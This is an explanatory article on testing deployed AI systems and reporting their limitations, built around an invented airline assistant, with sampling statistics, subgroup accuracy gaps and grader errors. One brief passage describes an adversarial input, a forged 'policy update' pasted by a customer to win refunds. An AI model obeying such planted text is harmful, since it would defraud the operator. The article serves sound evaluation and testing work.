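# Testing Deployed AI Systems on Ordinary, Unusual and Hostile Inputs, and Recording Their Limitations

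## What is tested in a deployed AI system, and what one accuracy figure leaves out

Testing an AI system means giving it inputs, grading the outputs, and using the grades to predict how the system will behave for the people who rely on it. These systems include chatbots, document classifiers, programming assistants, and agents that carry out tasks through other software. Developers test a system while building it, and organisations that buy it have reason to test it again because they will use it with their own customers, documents and rules. The results help people decide whether to release a system, which of two systems to use, what to repair and what to tell users. People most often quote a single percentage, the share of outputs that a grader (an answer key, a program, a person or another model) marked as right.

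A hypothetical airline has a customer-service assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a month, 92% of them correctly. It fails in the other 8,000, and the airline needs to know much more about those failures than how many there are.

### The model and the system around it

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus its architecture (the specification for computing with them). A system contains one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under *Recital 97* of the EU's AI Act, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. A deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and interface, as real users encounter it.

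The invented airline rents its model from an outside developer and supplies the rest of the system itself. Its staff wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. They also added software that fetches passages from a database of fare rules, a tool that looks up bookings and issues refunds, and a filter that blocks card numbers. Under Sun and colleagues' criteria, the system prompt, the fare database and the "temperature" setting (which controls how random the word choice is) are outside the model. The filter is harder to classify because it may have trained parameters of its own. A court dividing responsibility might have to decide whether the filter is part of the model, but the airline's testers don't, because any of these parts can change what a passenger reads.

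Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), a function of the model, the scaffolding around it and the context of use. They imagine two medical assistants built on the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model first ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies. When asked about a drug interaction, the first answers at once and the second waits until it has that information, a difference that no test of the model alone could reveal.

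Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces weeks of complaints about its programming agent to three product changes, none of which affected the API that gives other customers direct access to the models. One change, an instruction to keep replies short that was added to the agent's prompt, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and withdrew the instruction. The company has since committed to running a broad set of tests for every change to that prompt. Adding a tool, filter or database also changes the system, so a score from before the addition is a score for a different system.

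A fair objection to testing the whole system is that good engineering can be mistaken for a good model. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) answers that what to test depends on the claim being made. Someone comparing models should hold the surrounding software fixed and report it, but a claim about deployed behaviour requires testing the assembled system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) goes further and predicts that isolating the model will become impractical, partly because developers often do not disclose how their systems work internally. For the invented airline, the assembled system is clearly the right thing to test, because passengers never use the model on its own.

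### Held-out testing and the assumption behind it

The standard way to estimate how often a model will be right is to split the data. Developers train the model on one part, set the other part aside, and score the model on the part that it has not seen. For n held-out inputs, with outputs ŷᵢ and right answers yᵢ, the measured error is

error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

where ℓ is 0 for a right output and 1 for a wrong one. That is just the share of wrong outputs. What testers want to know is the expected error, the average over all the inputs still to come.

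*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together justify inferring a model's expected error from its measured error. The test data must be independent of the model, so the model must not be trained on them. They must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, meaning one unchanging mix of inputs. There must also be enough of them to keep sampling error, the chance variation from which inputs happen to be drawn, acceptably small.

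Test data can easily lose its independence, because developers who keep adjusting a model until its test score rises let the data shape the model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says the hope is that the test set "will serve as a fresh sample", and warns that reusing it appears to invalidate the statistical guarantee. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider some dependence tolerable, but it widens the error bounds and so requires larger samples. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, guards against the problem in a new testing programme by withholding the test data from developers.

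The condition that the distribution is fixed causes more trouble for a deployed system, because it depends on the inputs the system receives in use as well as on the test. The score estimates accuracy on the mix of inputs that the test was drawn from, so it predicts performance in use only if the mix in use is the same. Suppose the invented assistant gets 95% of routine requests right, such as seat changes and baggage questions, but only 80% of conversations about cancelled or delayed flights. Its overall accuracy will then fall as those conversations become a larger share of the total.

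| Invented airline assistant | Ordinary month | Month of storms |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests (95% right) | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Disrupted flights (80% right) | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Handled correctly overall | 92% | 86% |
| Failures | 8,000 | 14,000 |

Nobody has touched the assistant, and it is exactly as good at each kind of request as before. Failures rise by three quarters because the requests changed. (Had it been equally accurate on both kinds, the storms would have made no difference. A mismatch matters only along lines where performance differs, but testers seldom know all of those lines in advance.)

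The system itself can cause a gradual shift in the data. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes, once users adapt to a system, the model becomes part of the process that generates the data. Passengers who find that the assistant is good at seat changes may bring it harder problems, and last spring's conversations then no longer represent this autumn's.

The problem is worse with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that many developers share. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger population of questions like them. An airline that uses a general question-answering score to predict how well a system will answer its passengers is applying the score to a third population, conversations about its own fares and flights. Nothing about how the benchmark was built supports that prediction.

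### Ordinary, unusual and hostile inputs

Testers begin by writing down the conditions of use: the users, languages, tasks and circumstances for which the owner intends the system. The AI Act similarly defines a system's "intended purpose" to include "the specific context and conditions of use". These conditions differ between organisations, even for the same model, so NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for building customised assessments instead of one standard test.

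Testers sample representative inputs so that their mix matches what the system receives in use. The invented airline could draw them at random from its logs, keeping seat changes, refunds and lost bags in their real proportions. Testing on these inputs shows the system's failure rate in ordinary use. A failure rate is the share of inputs from a stated mix on which the grader marks the output as wrong or unacceptable.

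A random sample contains few rare events, though some of them matter a great deal. An edge case is a rare or extreme input, or an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, that the system may still meet. For example, the assistant may correctly handle a passenger with an infant, a ticket bought partly with points, and a connection on another airline when each occurs separately, but fail when one booking combines all three. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) recommends representative test data but also advises testing "boundary" or "tail-end" scenarios, where the system may perform poorly because it was trained on little relevant data. Another of the faults in Anthropic's programming agent was an edge case that appeared only after a session had sat idle for over an hour. It got past code reviews, automated tests and the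 staff's own daily use. Because testers choose which edge cases to try, the results show where a system fails but not how often it fails in use.

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen in order to make the system fail. For example, a customer on the invented airline's site might paste in a forged "policy update" that entitles everyone to a full refund. With such inputs, testers want to know how badly someone can make the system fail, which depends on who is trying, what they know and how many attempts they get. The wording alone does not determine whether an input is adversarial. A grieving passenger may ask for a refund after a death in the family, and a fraudster who has learned that such pleas work may type the same sentence.

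### Why the three results do not average

Suppose the invented airline runs 1,000 representative conversations and the assistant gets 920 right. It also passes 120 of 200 edge cases and resists 150 of 300 attacks. The pooled success rate is 1,190 out of 1,500, or 79%. If the testers then add 200 edge cases and the assistant again passes 60% of them, the pooled rate falls to 77%, although the assistant is unchanged. The pooled rate depends on how many tests of each kind the testers run, and it is not the success rate of any passenger or attacker.

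A manager choosing between two assistants may want one number all the same. The defensible choice is expected harm, which is the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its severity, summed over all kinds. But only the representative sample provides probabilities. The share of edge cases that fail doesn't show how often passengers will encounter edge cases. The number of attacks depends on what attackers stand to gain, and is likely to jump once one of them shares a trick that works. Anyone who calculates expected harm has to get those figures from elsewhere and should show them.

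In a pilot, NIST (2025) tested applications with fixed prompts, with people trying to break the applications' rules, and with people pursuing realistic tasks. These tests do not correspond exactly to the three kinds of input, but their results also differ from one another. On a ten-point scale of risk, where higher is worse, a travel planner scored 0.72 on fixed prompts, 2.88 under attack and 2.36 in realistic use. A meal planner scored 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80. Fixed prompts gave the travel planner its best result and the meal planner its worst. For both applications, the combined score that NIST reports equals the worst of the three scores. A mean would have given the meal planner 4.16. Using the worst score prevents better ones from masking it, but an application can then improve on the other two tests without changing its combined score, so readers still need the separate figures.

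### What the 92% leaves open

Even on representative inputs, an accuracy figure alone gives limited information. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) points out that held-out testing usually counts all inputs and all failures equally. The score therefore depends most on common inputs, and a system with 99% accuracy may still have severe faults in the remaining 1%.

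In the ordinary month, 4,000 of the invented airline's 8,000 failures fall on routine requests and 4,000 on disrupted flights. Disrupted flights make up only a fifth of the conversations, and those customers may be stuck at an airport. The overall accuracy figure would also be 92% if the failure rate were the same for both groups.

The percentage also doesn't reflect how serious the failures are. All 8,000 failures could be clumsy replies that make a customer type a booking number twice. Or 7,900 could be of that kind, while in the other 100 the assistant tells a passenger they don't need a visa for a destination that requires one. The airline would report 92% in both cases, but in the second, a hundred people would be turned back at a border.

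An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a failure will recur when a customer asks again. If each failure were an independent accident of word choice, asking again would usually produce the right answer, because the chance of two failures in a row would be 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%. If instead the fare database holds an outdated rule about pets in the cabin, everyone who asks about it gets the same wrong answer however often they ask, but engineers can remove that whole group of failures by correcting one entry.

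### What counts as a limitation

A limitation is a known, describable condition under which the system performs measurably worse. For example, the invented assistant would have a limitation if it misstated the baggage allowance in about three out of ten conversations about trips that include a flight on a partner airline. A single wrong answer about baggage is an error, and nobody can tell whether it reflects a limitation or happened by chance until someone tests similar conversations.

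A forbidden use is different from a performance limitation. The airline may prohibit passengers from asking the assistant whether they are fit to fly after surgery, and the prohibition stands even if the answers are good. Article 13 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, treats these matters separately. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the instructions for use must cover "limitations of performance", including the tested level of accuracy, the known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, when appropriate, results for specific groups of people. Risks from foreseeable misuse are listed in a separate entry.

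By this definition, the statement that the invented assistant fails in 8% of conversations is not yet a limitation. It includes no condition that a passenger could recognise, so nobody can use it to decide when to trust the reply and when to telephone instead.

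## Measuring accuracy on representative inputs, overall and by subgroup

To describe where a system fails, testers first need an overall failure rate with a known margin of error, and then a separate rate for each group of inputs. For both, they define the mix of inputs, draw a sample from it, have a grader score each output, and compute the share of correct outputs and its uncertainty.

### Drawing and scoring the sample

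Testers define the mix by deciding what counts as one input and which inputs to include. The invented airline counts a whole conversation as one input, because a single wrong reply about a visa can outweigh nine right ones. It includes every conversation from the past month, even those that passengers abandoned. Leaving those out would overstate the assistant's accuracy, since people tend to give up when it isn't helping them.

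Software then picks 400 conversations from the list at random, so that each has the same chance of selection. Complaints contain too many failures, and staff asked to choose typical cases are likely to choose the requests they know best. Both kinds of sample are quicker to collect, but nobody can calculate how far off they are. A random sample can also be off by chance, but there is a formula for the likely size of that error.

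Staff compare each conversation with the fare rules and the booking record, and mark it 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Graders make mistakes too, but for now we assume that these marks are correct. If the airline has changed the system prompt since those conversations, its testers have to run the inputs again.

### The margin of error

Suppose the invented assistant gets 368 of the 400 conversations right, or 92%. Another random 400 might have given 91% or 94%. The standard error is the typical size of this variation, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it beside every score. For right-or-wrong marks, with p the share that are right and n the number of inputs, it is

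SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error here is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400), or about 1.36 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 89.3% to 94.7%. In a month of 100,000 conversations, that range corresponds to between about 5,300 and 10,700 failures. The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

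The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations, so halving it takes four times as many. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 2,800. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the graders are too lenient, or next month's passengers ask about different things, the true rate may be well outside it.

The formula also becomes unreliable when samples are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test results for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a system gets every question right, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width at all, which would mean certainty after a dozen questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

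[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 368 out of 400, this gives 88.9% to 94.3%, almost the same as before. For 12 out of 12, it gives 76% to 100%, which is much more sensible than "exactly 100%".

### Questions that share a source

Both formulas assume that each input is an independent draw. Suppose that, to save time, the invented airline's testers choose 40 flights at random and take ten conversations about each. Passengers on the same cancelled flight ask similar questions, so if the assistant misinforms one of them, it probably misinforms several. Ten conversations about one flight therefore provide less information about the assistant's accuracy than ten about different flights.

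Survey statisticians measure the loss with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between sources. With m inputs from each source, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.1, ten conversations per flight give a design effect of 1.9. The airline's margin of error grows from 2.7 points to 3.7, and its 400 conversations give about as much precision as 210 independent ones.

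Testers who already have clustered results can correct the standard error directly. The usual correction adds up, for every pair of inputs from the same source, the product of their distances from the average score:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers all such pairs, in both orders. When inputs from one source tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises. Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, while the naive formula gave 0.44. The naive interval was therefore a third of its proper width, and the 9,622 questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which puts the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and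 0.86. The correction barely mattered for another reading test, RACE-H, where they were 0.51 and 0.46.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) held the number of questions fixed and changed only the number of sources they came from. The questions were from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated by varying details in templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With 100 problems from ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, but ordinary 95% intervals stayed as narrow as before and contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much weaker for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where 40 tasks from two repositories were about as informative as 26 tasks drawn at random.

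Correcting afterwards doesn't work well when there are very few sources. In Qiu's tests, intervals from resampling whole repositories contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated samples, this brought coverage back to 93–98% for scores that count a single attempt.

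The hypothetical airline can avoid the problem when measuring accuracy over the past month by drawing conversations at random from the whole list instead of flight by flight. But the problem returns when the airline wants to predict next month's accuracy. A month may contain only two storms, and even thousands of conversations about them show only how the system performed in those two storms.

### What repeated answers add

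A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers can also run every input several times and average the marks. This removes some of the variation in the score but not all of it. Let x be the chance that the system gets a particular input right, and σ² the variance of its marks on that input from one run to the next. With K runs per input, the variance of an input's average mark is

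Var(x) + average σ² / K

and dividing by n gives the variance of the overall score. More runs shrink only the second term. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. Testers who rerun a fixed set of questions and report the spread of the totals have measured prediction noise alone.

Miller works through a case in which x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. More runs can cut it further, but never by more than two thirds.

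Most deployed systems are more predictable than that, so repeating inputs improves the accuracy estimate less. Suppose the invented assistant always gets 90% of conversations right, always gets 6% wrong, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 4%. Its accuracy is 92%. Running each of the 400 conversations five times reduces the standard error from 1.36 percentage points to 1.28. Using the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different conversations would reduce it to 0.61. Repetition makes more sense when new inputs are scarce or expensive, or when testers want to know whether a particular failure will recur.

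Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to remove the randomness in its answers, because this can turn questions that the model gets right some of the time into ones that it always gets right or always gets wrong. In one of his examples, a temperature of zero triples the variance that repeating the questions cannot remove. In another, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. Changing a deployed system's temperature for a test also means testing a different system from the one that people use.

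### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Data noise matters only to someone who cares about questions beyond those in the test. Wang's example of a case where it doesn't matter is a driving theory test with a published list of questions, because a learner only needs to do well on those. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls accuracy on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The same 92% can estimate either one, but the intervals around it differ.

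The report tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, because generalized accuracy takes into account that the benchmark's makers could have picked other questions. According to NIST, some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

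The common formula, the standard deviation of the marks divided by √n, turned out to be valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. It counts the differences between questions as uncertainty even when the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, several runs per question gave narrower intervals, and a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) gave the narrowest. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

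log(chance right / chance wrong) = the system's ability − the question's difficulty

and estimates abilities and difficulties together from everyone's answers. The extra precision depends on the assumptions being roughly true. A GLMM does give testers some ways to check them, but a small team may reasonably prefer the wider interval that needs fewer assumptions.

These models also separate noise between runs from noise between questions. The language models tested scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. They were more consistent from run to run on the table problems, but their performance varied more from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the noise in a score less for the table problems than for the arguments.

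The invented airline wants generalized accuracy. Last month's 400 conversations are over, and the next passengers will bring others.

### Dividing the total by language

Passengers write to the invented assistant in English, Spanish and several other languages. Suppose its true accuracy, which the testers don't yet know, differs by language.

| Invented airline | Share of traffic | Handled correctly | Failures per month | Expected in a random 400 |
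|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 94% | 5,100 | 340 |
| Spanish | 12% | 84% | 1,920 | 48 |
| Other languages | 3% | 67% | 990 | 12 |
| All | 100% | 92% | about 8,000 | 400 |

The overall figure is the average of the three rates, weighted by traffic: 0.85 × 94% + 0.12 × 84% + 0.03 × 67% = 92%. A passenger who writes in Portuguese has a one-in-three chance of a failed conversation, but this barely affects the overall figure. If the assistant stopped working in all the other languages, overall accuracy would fall only to 90%, a drop that could easily go undetected in a sample of 400.

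A random sample of 400 will contain about 12 conversations in other languages, though anything from 6 to 19 would be unsurprising. If the assistant gets 8 of the 12 right, the Wilson interval runs from 39% to 86%. If its true accuracy is about two-thirds, it still has nearly a one-in-five chance of getting at least 10 right, which would make these passengers seem about as well served as the Spanish speakers. To measure accuracy for these passengers to within five percentage points, the testers need about 340 such conversations, which would require a plain random sample of more than 11,000.

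Stratified sampling is cheaper. The testers sort the list into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample within each. They can then oversample, taking more from a small group than its share of traffic, and correct for this when they calculate the total. With W the share of traffic of each group, p its measured accuracy and n its sample size:

overall accuracy = Σ W × p

SE = √(Σ W² × p(1 − p) / n)

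If the airline graded 200 English conversations, 100 Spanish ones and 100 in other languages, the raw share of right answers would be about 85%, but that sample doesn't match the mix of languages in its real traffic. Weighting each language group by its share of that traffic brings the figure back to 92%.

| Margin of error, in points | Random 400 | Oversampled 400 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5 | 3.3 |
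| Spanish | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| Other languages | about 27 | 9.2 |
| Overall | 2.7 | 2.9 |

For the same grading work, the airline learns far more about its smallest group and loses very little precision on the total.

Oversampling small groups can make the overall estimate less accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment that used 200 human labels to estimate the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on an exam-style benchmark. The questions were grouped by the model's confidence. Dividing the labels equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 points in the overall estimate. Dividing them in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points, and the theoretically best division, which also accounts for how much scores vary within each group, reduced it to 2.41.

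*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains that stratifying in proportion to traffic can also make the overall accuracy estimate more precise, because it removes the variance that comes from differences between groups. The gain depends on how much the groups differ. For the invented airline, sampling 340 English, 48 Spanish and 12 other conversations would cut the standard error only from 1.36 to 1.33 points, because nearly all the variation is between conversations in the same language.

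When failures are very rare, testers can combine stratification with importance sampling. They sample more heavily from inputs that a rough indicator marks as likely failures, then weight each graded input in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, shows that under mild conditions the combination estimates accuracy without bias and with less error than either technique alone. An extremely misleading indicator can cancel this reduction in error.

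All these calculations assume that the testers know each input's group. Suppose the invented airline's language detector finds every conversation in other languages but also puts 1% of the English and Spanish ones in that group. This adds 970 conversations to the real 3,000 and raises the group's apparent accuracy from 67% to 73%. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, derive a correction that uses the labeller's known accuracy to recover the true error rate. Its simple form assumes that the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the tested system's, but their experiments show that this isn't always so. For example, a short message full of typing errors could easily cause both the language detector and the assistant to make mistakes.

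### Gaps between groups of people

The best-known demonstration that averages can hide such gaps is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing set of test faces and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by sex and skin type.

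Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Grouping people by gender or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's program had an error rate of 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. The African photographs were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African photographs alone, which were of good quality and included both skin types. All of Microsoft's errors on those photographs were on darker-skinned women.

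Those programs date from 2017, but gaps between groups persist in much newer systems. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on tasks that involve apps such as email and a calendar, in English and in machine translation into ten other languages. They counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Every agent did worse outside English, by between 8.8 and 18.4 points on average. The agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and 73.6% in the other languages. It lost 12.6 points on tasks that test searching, but only 2.6 on those that test adaptability. Its overall gap grew to 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed, so users who try only once would notice a larger difference than the any-of-three score implies.

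Larger models didn't close the gap. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, the average score in the other languages trailed English by 8.1 points for the lowest-scoring model and 12.7 for the highest-scoring. But scores rose in every language, and the average for the other languages rose from about 55% of the English score to about 60%. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters more.

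Errors in the test caused some of the measured gap. In one English task, the agent has to find events whose titles begin with "Research". In the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions, "titles" was translated as "job titles", and an agent that had solved the English task on all three attempts failed every time. Caciolai and colleagues sorted the Claude agent's failures by cause and attributed 55% of its gap to the agent, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the automatic grader. Five people checked a sample of 140 of these judgements and agreed with 91% of them. A company that tests its Spanish service with translated English questions risks the same distortion, and can avoid it by sampling real Spanish conversations.

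Another drawback of real conversations is that people who write in different languages may also want different things. The invented assistant's ten-point gap between English and Spanish could exist because it understands Spanish less well, or because Spanish-speaking passengers more often have complicated family bookings. Similarly, Qiu found that much of the apparent difference between repositories in programming tasks disappeared after allowing for how hard the tasks were. A warning to passengers may not need to identify the cause, since Spanish speakers get worse service either way. But engineers need to know it, because they could spend months improving the assistant's Spanish when the problem is with family bookings. They can find out by comparing English and Spanish conversations about the same kind of request.

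### Searching for subgroups that nobody named

Language is an obvious way to divide the traffic, but some subgroups where the system does poorly are combinations that no one would think to check. Slice discovery searches for these automatically, starting from a list of failures, each of which may be an accident or part of a pattern. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, possibly because it treats cold places as northern. To test this, they asked whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, and it wrongly answered "South".

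Many early methods grouped failures that were close together in a neural network's internal representation and then tried to describe each group. The descriptions could be useless, such as "a photo of setup by banana", which Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) quote in *HIBUG2*. Their method for image-recognition systems, HiBug2, starts with the descriptions. A language model that can read images proposes features that might matter, such as the main object's colour, background clutter or the picture's sharpness, and labels every test image with a value for each feature. A search program then calculates the accuracy for each combination of values.

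The number of combinations grows very quickly. Twenty yes-or-no features already give 9,120 combinations of three. Adding a condition can never make a subgroup larger, so once a subgroup has fewer than ten images, HiBug2 discards it along with every narrower version of it. For combinations of four features, this and other shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

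Chen and colleagues called a subgroup weak if its accuracy was at least 20 points below the overall figure. On pictures of five kinds of bear, they found 1,086 weak subgroups for one image classifier, 499 for a second and 384 for a third. The first classifier tended to mistake white teddy bears that weren't holding anything for polar bears. They also predicted weak subgroups that the test images didn't cover, either by replacing one value with a similar one or by asking a language model. On these predicted subgroups, performance dropped by 7.6% to 64.6%, depending on the task and the method.

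People can also help with the search. In active slice discovery, a method from Zhang and colleagues, a program selects examples and a person judges whether each one belongs to the same pattern as the others. The program selects the examples it is least certain about, to get the most information from each answer. In tests on online comments labelled for toxicity, the best version identified which comments readers had marked with "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy after 250 answers, out of 12,504 available. Subgroups with a distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easy to learn from a few hundred answers, while "disagree" and "sad" were much harder for most versions.

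That experiment is only partial evidence that the method will find unknown weaknesses, because people had already defined the subgroups in the data. It shows that once someone suspects a pattern, a program can learn, with little effort, which cases fit it. At the invented airline, for example, after three complaints about partner-airline baggage, a staff member could answer a few hundred yes-or-no questions and get an estimate of which other conversations fit the same pattern.

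### False alarms and fresh data

Anyone who compares many subgroups will find some that look weak by chance. Suppose the invented airline sorts 2,000 conversations into 40 topics of 50 each, and the assistant's true accuracy is 92% on every topic. There is about an 83% chance that at least one topic will score 84% or lower, as bad as the real result for Spanish. A manager who looks only at the lowest score would then order repairs to a topic that the assistant handles as well as the others.

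HiBug2's rule can have the same problem. If a classifier were right 78% of the time on every kind of image, about one in twenty subgroups of ten images would still fall at least 20 points below the average by chance. A search through thousands of combinations could therefore produce hundreds of false alarms. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that some of the subgroups such methods find reflect noise. They rank subgroups by how similar their members are and how consistently the system makes the same mistake on them, and they penalize very small subgroups. The ranking helps people decide which subgroups to examine first, but a high rank doesn't prove that the weakness is real.

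One safeguard is to require stronger evidence of a weakness in any one subgroup as the number of subgroups grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests, so with 40 topics a 5% threshold becomes 0.125%. This reduces false alarms but hides many real weaknesses in small subgroups. It is also hard to apply when a program has searched thousands of overlapping combinations, or when an analyst has tried a few dozen ideas without recording them.

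A better safeguard is to use the search only to identify subgroups that may be weak, then test each one on data that the search didn't use. In the airline's example, a topic that scored 84% by luck has only about a 4% chance of scoring that low again on 50 new conversations. A bigger second sample also makes it easier to confirm a real weakness. If the true accuracy is 84%, 200 new conversations will typically give an interval from about 79% to 89%, which is below the overall 92%. Chen and colleagues did something comparable when they retrained a classifier on 500 extra images from its weak subgroups and scored it on separate test data. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% when they chose the extra images at random. So at least some of the subgroups were really weak, although this doesn't show which ones.

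The new sample also gives a fairer estimate of how bad the weakness is. When one subgroup stands out among forty, its low accuracy probably reflects some bad luck as well as a real fault, and it will usually look better the second time. The airline should therefore publish the rate from the new sample. If a topic comes up only 30 times a month, collecting 200 new conversations will take about seven months. In the meantime, the airline can warn its staff about the topic, but it shouldn't quote a failure rate to passengers.

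## How outputs are graded, and how grading errors distort results

All the intervals so far assume that the grades are correct. Once testers know how often a grader is wrong and in which direction, they can estimate the resulting error and partly correct it.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it takes in | What it returns | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The output and a stored answer | Match or no match | The stored answer is wrong, or the output is right in a form the key doesn't allow |
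| Program that checks the outcome | The database or files after the task | Pass or fail | It rejects a valid alternative, or passes a system that did nothing |
| Person with a rubric (written criteria) | The conversation and the records behind it | A mark, often with reasons | Different people give different marks when the criteria are unclear |
| Another model | The conversation and grading instructions | A mark, often with reasons | Leniency, a preference for long or confident answers, different marks on a rerun |

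Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 tasks from four benchmarks for AI agents that use software tools. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%. The rates were 9.8% and 20% on the two benchmarks that use programs as graders, and 13.5% and 30.5% on the two that use models.

In one task, a simulated customer cancelled two bookings and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the answer key required the characters "1628", a total that included the cancelled bookings, so the agent was marked as failing. In another task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. The grading program compared the database with its expected state, found no difference, and passed the agent.

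Benchmarks fairly often give credit to systems that do nothing. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found that an agent that takes no action passes the database check on about one in six of them. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of an earlier benchmark in the same family, reports that the original scoring didn't count empty or malformed outputs as failures, which inflated the scores of small models. Together, wrong answer keys and lax checks make systems look more alike than they are, because wrong keys lower the scores of good systems and lax checks raise the scores of bad ones.

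People can recognise a valid solution that nobody anticipated, but they are slow. Vaghasiya's experts needed about 10.8 minutes per task. At that pace, the invented airline would need 72 hours of work to grade 400 conversations and 18,000 hours to grade a whole month. People also disagree. For *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark of data-processing tasks, three engineers independently worked out the answers for 30 data columns whose stored answers looked wrong. The engineers seldom agreed, so the benchmark's editors concluded that no single answer was clearly right and dropped the columns.

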